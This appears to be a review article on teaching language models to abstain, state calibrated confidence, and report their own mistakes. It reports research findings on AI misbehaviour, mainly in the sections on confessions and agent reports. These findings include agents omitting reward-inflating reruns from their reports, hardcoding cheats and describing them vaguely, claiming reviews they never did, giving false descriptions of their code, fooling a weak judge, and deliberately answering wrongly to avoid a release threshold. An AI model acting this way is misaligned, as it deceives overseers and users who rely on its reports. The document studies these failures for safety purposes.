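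With 93% abstention at the lowest threshold, there was little room for an increase. The models might also have been following the rule but greatly underestimating their accuracy, which would put their confidence in nearly every answer below 50%. Moon's other results make these explanations less convincing. With the added line, four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and the higher threshold raised this by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one, which a model following the rule would do only if its confidence in the answer had changed. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model.

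Moon also removed the need for models to estimate their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Knowing the probability clearly did not solve the problem, as the models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. However, the test did not fully isolate their use of the threshold, because some models gave their own view of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability.

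Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be true, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and released only answers whose corrected estimates were above the threshold. The share of questions answered was 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75%, and 4% at 90%. This method clearly beat the models' own decisions at 50%, but not at 75%. When Moon corrected the estimates on one trivia collection and used them on another with more obscure questions, the system did worse at 75% than if it had never answered. Fine-tuning one model to follow two thresholds did not make it follow others consistently.

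The finding that models ignore the threshold only partly holds for the largest ones. In two models with 32 billion parameters, raising the threshold still changed abstention by only about a point with the added line. But the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. They scored below zero at 75% and 90% because they still answered too often. Earlier work that Moon cites found the opposite mistake in GPT-4o, which abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Large models thus respond to the threshold without matching it to their real chance of being right. A test of open rubrics therefore needs several penalties, because a high abstention rate under one penalty may only reflect the wording of the prompt.

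### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that separates knowledge from guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its measures as follows:

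accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and ignores refusals, so its threshold is 50%. The table combines Artificial Analysis' results from late October, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), with its later results for Claude Fable 5.2. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The words in brackets are reasoning settings.

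| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time instead of declining or getting part of it right. Overall, only about one in eight of its answers is wrong. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

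Models have improved considerably since the test began. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that the best frontier models scored only slightly above 0. The current version is harder because the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. Some of the progress comes from knowing more, but models with similar scores also differ greatly in how much they guess. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, against 63% and 51% for Astra. By these figures, Astra gave about two and a half times as many wrong answers as Argon.

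More guessing can also cancel out an improvement in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the net score stayed level.

The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If each wrong answer in the table lost 9 points instead of 1 and the models answered as before, Fable 5.2 would drop from first place to a score of about −30, and Argon would lead with about 30. Someone using a model to prepare for a pub quiz would choose Fable 5.2, but someone who could not check the answers and stood to lose a lot from a false one might prefer Argon.

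At least one prominent leaderboard now gives credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% in its main Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model doesn't get right, so a model's index score can fall when it gets one more question right. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9. If it got one of those 9 right, its hallucination rate would rise from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20, and its index score would fall slightly.

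## How is a model trained to state its confidence or decline to answer?

A developer can have a language model's doubt signalled without retraining the model. As in Moon's experiments, software outside the model can withhold doubtful answers, and the developer can change the threshold for withholding them at any time. Retraining is worth the expense only if it works better than this software.

### Reading confidence from a finished model

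A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer with almost no extra computation. But long answers score lower because they contain more tokens. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the result also mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. If a model always writes either "Paris" or "The capital is Paris", with equal probability, each answer gets 50% even though both name the same city. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

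Models can rate their own confidence when asked, but the ratings are often uninformative. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found that 80.7% of the readable ratings were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was right.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) investigated what models' confidence ratings measure. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that did not reason before answering, stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 51% to 68% of the time, compared with 62% to 80% for token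 probabilities, where 50% is chance.

Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Researchers at Anthropic introduced this score, P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and found that it worked better when the model first saw several of its other attempts. Computing P(True) requires a second pass through the model and access to its token probabilities. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. These predictions partly generalised to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

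Software can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then measures how spread out the groups are:

semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that methods that compare meanings performed most consistently. However, generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and these methods miss any error that the model repeats in every answer.

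A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. It takes little compute to run, but a developer needs access to the activations and a set of answers marked right or wrong. People without such access can use methods that need only the model's output. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 of these methods. None was best under all conditions, though combinations of several signals did well under most.

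Labelled answers can also correct a score that is too high or too low. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used 500 labelled answers to recalibrate P(True) for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They averaged results over thresholds of 65% and 85%. Before the correction, the system answered 71% of trivia questions and got 36% of those wrong. Afterwards it answered 20% and got 23% of those wrong. Recalibration depends on new questions resembling the labelled ones. When they applied the same correction to a different collection of questions, 64% of the answers the system gave were wrong.

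### Teaching "I don't know" by example

Early attempts to train abstention used supervised fine-tuning. R-Tuning (2024) finds questions that a model cannot answer and trains it to reply "I don't know" to them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with a version of R-Tuning. This version samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is right, replaces the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

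These labels describe what the model could answer before training, and they go out of date as it learns. The model may also learn to use the phrase too widely. Wei and colleagues tuned a model this way on factual questions, then gave it school mathematics problems. It declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. Without the tuning, the model solved 83%.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Reinforcement learning can instead score the confidence that a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own doubts and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward was:

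reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared gap between this value and the stated confidence is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so honest reporting gets the best expected score. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Stating 1.0 gives a penalty of 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, or 0.30 on average. For any true chance *p* and stated confidence *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

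The squared gap alone would be a bad reward, because a model could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and receive no penalty. The correctness term prevents this. A model that accurately states its probability *p* of being right now receives an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so it gets a higher reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The weighting of the reward's two terms affects accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. When they used the squared gap alone, accuracy fell almost to zero. If the squared gap counts double, an honest answer with probability *p* of being correct receives an average reward of *p*(2*p* − 1). This is negative when *p* is below 50%, so the model gets a higher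 reward by deliberately answering wrongly. The model trained this way got 10% of the hardest questions right in a reading test, compared with 20% when the squared gap counted once and 21% when they rewarded only correctness. Logarithmic loss, another proper scoring rule, creates the same incentive below about 65%, because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics and science. The middle four rows of the table all use one model, which was rewarded only for correctness, and differ in how the researchers read its confidence.

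| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
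| Correctness reward, second model as classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, the calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary reinforcement learning but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The classifier nearly matched the new reward's result on unfamiliar subjects, but it requires training and running a second large model.

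Token probabilities did better than the table suggests. On HotpotQA they ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, against 69% for the new method, so recalibration could probably have removed much of their error there. The probabilities were too high because the model had usually reached its answer while reasoning, before writing it.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, and asking the model to analyse its doubts added only a little. Without the analysis, the new method's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its error only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and a classifier also reached 0.10.

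### Rewarding abstention

A model that states its confidence still needs software to apply a threshold for abstaining. Wei and colleagues trained the model itself to decide when to abstain. Their method, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If three responses are wrong and one abstains, the average is −0.75. Abstaining scores above that, so the algorithm makes it more likely. If two are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.25, and the algorithm makes abstaining less likely. If the reward treated abstentions as errors, all four responses in the first group would score the same, and the algorithm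 would not make abstaining more likely.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other collections. The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B without retrieved documents.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
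| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL declined about the same number of questions, but TruthRL gave 11 more right answers per 100 questions. With retrieved documents, TruthRL raised the share of right answers from 38% to 44% and cut the share of wrong ones from 54% to 19%. Unlike R-Tuning, which collapsed on school mathematics, TruthRL also transferred to that subject, solving 84.6% of the problems and declining only 2.7%.

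Other models lost more correct answers. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, although its wrong answers also fell, from 61% to 13%. Raising the reward for abstaining can also remove more correct answers than wrong ones. When the researchers raised it from 0 to 0.5 for Llama with documents, correct answers on CRAG fell from 56.6% to 50.5%, while wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%.

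### When a model stops answering

Some models trained this way stop answering altogether. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a model that gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 4.5 points for an error, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones, but the simulated model learned to decline everything.

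The collapse begins because the same parameters influence whether the model answers easy and hard questions. Early in training, losses on hard questions outweigh gains on easy ones, so the algorithm lowers the model's general tendency to answer. If the model answers with probability *s*, the size of each correction is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 50% but only about 0.001 when *s* is 0.1%. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens by the same factor, so once the model has almost stopped answering, there is little pressure on it to start again. Meanwhile, its average reward has risen from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

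Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a training mixture on which answering every question lost points. They tracked 500 separate questions that the model got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 100% to below 1%. When the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A version with 7 billion parameters also collapsed, then began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

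The training algorithm can also distort the penalty. Many algorithms divide the rewards for a group of responses by their spread. If seven responses abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one receives the same correction whether its penalty was 1 point or 9. On questions that the model rarely answers, the effective confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%, whatever the developer intended. This may partly explain why TruthRL avoided trouble, since its penalty was 1. Che and colleagues also suggest that answering every question may not have been a losing strategy on TruthRL's training questions.

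To fix this, the researchers make the model answer every training question, reward it for correct answers and accurate confidence reports, and apply the threshold only when the model is in use. With this training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions in the easier group and got 94% right. The researchers read its confidence from its internal state, so they did not test whether it could express the same confidence in words.

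Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, kept abstention inside the model but changed what training maximises:

(1 − *c*) × log(chance of success) + *c* × log(1 − chance of error)

A higher *c* makes the model more cautious. As the chance of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the formula strongly pushes a model that always declines towards answering. The drawback is that the formula never favours declining every time. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right and *c* is 0.8, the formula is highest when the model answers a quarter of the time, whereas a plain reward of 0.8 for declining would favour never answering. In a test on mathematics problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a plain reward of 0.4 for declining ended up declining every problem. With the new formula, it solved 21% of its training problems and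 declined 58%.

Other methods, including *TIAR* (2026) and UCPO, adjust the credit for abstaining as training proceeds. This may delay a collapse, but it does not stop corrections from weakening, the problem Che and colleagues identified.

### Does training beat an outside threshold?

Methods for getting a model to decline to answer are hard to compare fairly, because a model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three collections of factual questions.

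The first comparison was between TruthRL and the original model before this training, with a threshold on semantic entropy used to decide which of the original model's answers to withhold. Of the questions TruthRL declined, 84.3% were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which questions to decline, and it made fewer errors only because training had improved its answers.

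The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and added a probe with a threshold. The table shows the average share of released answers that were wrong. Each row uses the coverage of the trained method named in that row.

| Trained method | Its own errors | Original model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
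| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The advantage over TruthRL was small and came from the one model that Alibaba had built for reasoning. On the other two, TruthRL was slightly ahead on average. But the outside threshold also let the researchers choose how many questions the system answered. Retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.5 changed the share of questions it answered by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings, but in Wei and colleagues' own test, the same change raised abstention from 15% to 34%.

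Terven and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping answering separate from judging answers. They trained extra parameters to judge 8,000 of Qwen3-14B's answers as right or wrong, without changing the answering model. With this selector, the model answered 31% of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With recalibrated P(True), it answered 20%, and 23% of those answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning on the answering model gave inconsistent results across three runs. Its best version answered 28% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong, and each run took about three times as long as training the selector.

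Neither approach transferred well to the second collection of questions. The selector got 43% of its released answers wrong there, and would have scored better under the study's rule by declining every question. Automatic grading overstated the errors, since a review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that the software had marked wrong. Correcting these grades did not establish that the selector did better than declining every question in that collection.

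The best evidence for training a model to abstain comes from Arora and colleagues, who trained a model to follow five instructions ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model got 79.1% wrong when told to always attempt an answer and 8.9% wrong when told to avoid guessing, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It solved at most 20.9% under the first instruction, so under the second it declined at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong.

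Across several mathematics tests, it solved more problems with fewer errors than a model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward and combined with an outside threshold. The researchers did not compare it with an accuracy-trained model and a probe, the combination that did best on factual questions. Its caution carried over to unanswerable questions in history, medicine and other fields. With the most cautious instruction, it scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, against 0.59 for a standard assistant model of the same size.

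Training the model itself to decide when to decline has a clearer advantage in tasks with many steps, where it may need to stop before it has an answer. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. When they rewarded only completed games, the model finished 67% of games and hit a mine in 17%. When they also gave credit for surviving without finishing, it finished 77% and hit a mine in 6%. A standard algorithm with the same credit for surviving never hit a mine but also never finished a game.

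## Can a model find and report its own mistakes?

Abstaining prevents some wrong answers. To limit the harm from an error it has already made, a model has to detect the error, then correct it or admit it to whoever is relying on the work. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. A coding agent might detect that its program fails on empty files but leave this out of its report, or admit the fault without being able to fix it. It might also remove the fault without detecting it, by rewriting the program for some other reason.

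### Rechecking without outside help

The simplest way to look for errors is to ask the model to check its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on the leading models of the time. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again using the review. It then repeated the last two steps once.

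| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows why earlier studies had found that self-correction worked. Their software stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the answer key, so the model could change only wrong answers. With that rule, even random guessing would raise a multiple-choice score. GPT-4 was given 200 questions per test, so its fall from 95.5% to 91.5% is a difference of eight questions.

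A review improves accuracy only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. GPT-4 started with 95.5% of the mathematics questions right. If a review spoiled only 5% of those answers, accuracy would fall by 4.8 points, more than the 4.5 points available from correcting every error. The more accurate a model already is, the more reliably it must tell right answers from wrong ones for a review to help. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not do this. They also suspected that asking a model to look for problems makes it more likely to change its answer, which would explain why GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped so sharply on questions where several options looked plausible.

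Voting was a better use of the extra computation than mutual criticism. Three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's mathematics over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

These results do not apply to a coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message, because the message is evidence from outside the model. They also come from changing the prompts given to already trained models, and developers have since trained models specifically to check their own work.

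### Training a model to grade its own proofs

Rewarding correct final answers does not teach a model to check its reasoning, because faulty reasoning that ends in the right number earns the full reward. This method also doesn't suit many mathematical proofs, which have no final number to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Without this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

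The team built the verifier first. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The team then trained the verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict the mathematicians' grade. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between the two grades, so it could earn full reward by grading a bad proof correctly while inventing the flaws it listed.

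Experts therefore also marked the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws listed in an analysis existed and justified the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by this judgement raised the average quality of its analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier produced those quality scores, so they are weaker evidence than new marks from the experts would be.

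The team then trained the generator, the model that writes the proofs. It had to follow each proof with its own assessment in the verifier's format. With the format correct, its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × (1 − |own grade − proof grade|) × quality of assessment

The verifier grades the proof, and a meta-verification check scores the quality of the assessment. The table shows the reward for assessments with the highest quality score.

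| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that submits a worthless proof earns a reward only if it admits the proof is bad, and then at most 0.24. It earns far more by finding and repairing the flaw before submitting the proof, so this formula avoids the incentive to fail on purpose that Tan and colleagues found in some rewards for stated confidence. However, the model's grade for its own proof is less informative than a probability. If a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless, the model maximises its expected reward by giving itself full marks.

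As the generator improved, people took longer to find the flaws in its proofs. The team had the verifier analyse each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic grades replaced human ones entirely.

To test the self-assessment, Shao and colleagues used 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model made 32 separate series of attempts at each problem. Within a series, it revised its proof until it gave itself full marks or had made eight attempts. The researchers scored the proofs with their own verifier. Average quality rose substantially as they allowed more attempts, and the proofs the model graded highest were significantly better than the average.

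Human experts graded a further test, in which the model wrote and checked at least 64 proofs per problem and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified real flaws in its proof. Training had therefore improved both detection and correction of errors, at least in a subject where a checker can check every step against explicit standards. Much less of a business plan or a medical forecast can be checked this way.

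### A separate reward for admitting faults

Training may discourage a model from mentioning a flaw even if it can detect it. A reward model that judges the whole answer may give a lower score if the answer admits to a shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that penalty.

The model first answers a request, and the usual reward model scores the answer. The model then receives a system message, an instruction from the developer's software, to produce a second output called a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implied instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. DeepSeek added its two rewards together, but OpenAI applies the confession's reward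 only to the confession. If the model cheated and the first reward model did not detect it, the model keeps the reward for its answer and earns another for admitting the cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to follow this instruction.

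OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to make it cheat, ignore instructions, hallucinate or pursue hidden aims. On average, the chance that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess was 4.4%. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it fails to confess, so 4.4% would mean that it left about 9% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of its responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

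Another experiment used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions on tasks with word limits like those in the letter. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it, so the answers appeared to improve while getting worse. The confessions, however, became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed nearly 100% of the time when it had broken the instructions.

OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, because it used little computation and data, and the confessions still contained errors. Confessions also do not prevent misbehaviour. They mainly help developers monitor a model and find faults in its training.

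Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model rarely confessed to things it had not done. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had broken an instruction. Before training, it had often said only that it was unsure.

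On one test, however, the model gave fewer full confessions after training. It had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to get questions wrong on purpose. In most of the failures, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid crossing that threshold, which is what someone deciding whether to trust the model would most want to know.

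### Is honesty the easiest way to earn the reward?

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that learns to fool the judge of its answers usually won't learn to fool the judge of its confessions, because telling the truth takes less effort. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Reinforcement learning will favour the trick. Suppose a false confession would also fool its judge 50% of the time. To confess honestly, the model only has to point to the line of code containing the trick, and the judge only has to check that line. If an honest confession convinces the judge more than 50% of the time, reinforcement learning will favour honesty.

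A model can also do better by hiding a mistake than by admitting it. If the trick is so subtle that the judge accepts a false report of good conduct 99% of the time, and the judge misunderstands 5% of honest explanations, then the false report succeeds more often than the honest one. Confirming that an answer has no faults requires the judge to examine all of it, which can be as hard as judging the answer in the first place. The word-count experiment was a favourable case, because anyone can confirm a confessed miscount by counting the words in one sentence.

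The argument also assumes that the model can recognise what it did wrong. A model that does not detect its mistake will report that nothing is wrong. OpenAI found that most missed confessions occurred because the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or unaware of its mistake. Confessions therefore work better for deliberate shortcuts than for honest errors, which are the main risk for a doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot.

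The research group Epoch AI found an error of this kind when it gave models tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A confession based on the same understanding would have repeated the mistake.

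Models can also misjudge the quality of their work when nothing in it is plainly false. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, in a later round with six recent models, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias weakens any process where a model reviews its own drafts, since the model may stop revising too early or discard a person's improvement. Preferring its own work is different from failing to spot a specific error, and DeepSeek's model did learn to find flaws in its own proofs. But that model had trained on thousands of problems with a checker that penalised undeserved praise, and most office work has no comparable checker.

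The form of a confession also limits what it covers. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about the instructions it lists but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, may find such problems. In several of their tests that measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They suggest using both, because future models may reason in ways that people cannot read, and confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning.

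Training one model both to answer and to report its mistakes honestly could also affect its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to do the reporting. The adapter is switched on only when the model reviews its answer, so training it cannot change the answer itself. For a similar reason, Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector to judge answers.

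### What agents leave out of their reports

When an agent works for hours, a person may read only its final report. Several studies from the autumn of 2026 compared such reports with records of what the agents had done.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better way of training models. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Both recognised in their written reasoning that this would inflate their results, but neither properly admitted it in its report. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's report did not mention its repeats.

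Larger studies found similar omissions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review jobs with a list of files to read. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose that it was incomplete. Each agent's context (the text available to it while it worked) included a record of its actions, so an accurate report required no difficult judgement about quality. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely than agents that had opened every file to miss defects the researchers had planted.

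Vague wording can also hide a fault. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied agents that cheated on programming tasks by adding special cases that broke the specification. In about a third of these episodes, the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The true share may be higher, because some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. Judges found 259 reports that disclosed the conflict with the specification at least partly, but many used neutral phrases such as "compatibility value", from which a user would not learn that the code broke the rules.

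Some reports are false. In a few days of tests that peralice (2026) calls "very tentative" in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions using numbers slightly different from those in its code. The difference changed what the code did. The descriptions were so convincing that peralice at first thought the automatic graders had wrongly marked honest work as cheating.

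Admissions of failure have proved more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) gave coding agents the task of building or improving other agents, then compared their final reports with logs of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the job was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did so. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code without ever running the final version. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone with limited time should check reports of success first.

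Models predict their own behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) described situations to models in general terms and asked how they would behave. The models' answers barely predicted what they did and understated harmful behaviour. Asking how AI assistants in general would behave gave better predictions than asking about the model itself.

A coding agent may admit that a claim was wrong or unsupported when a user disputes it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected such cases, but they cannot show how often a challenge works, because the collection leaves out agents that stood by a false claim. An admission can also be mistaken, as when GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers when asked to review them. A user who doubts an agent's claim that the tests passed therefore learns more by running the tests than by asking the agent again.

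## When should a system pass a case to a person?

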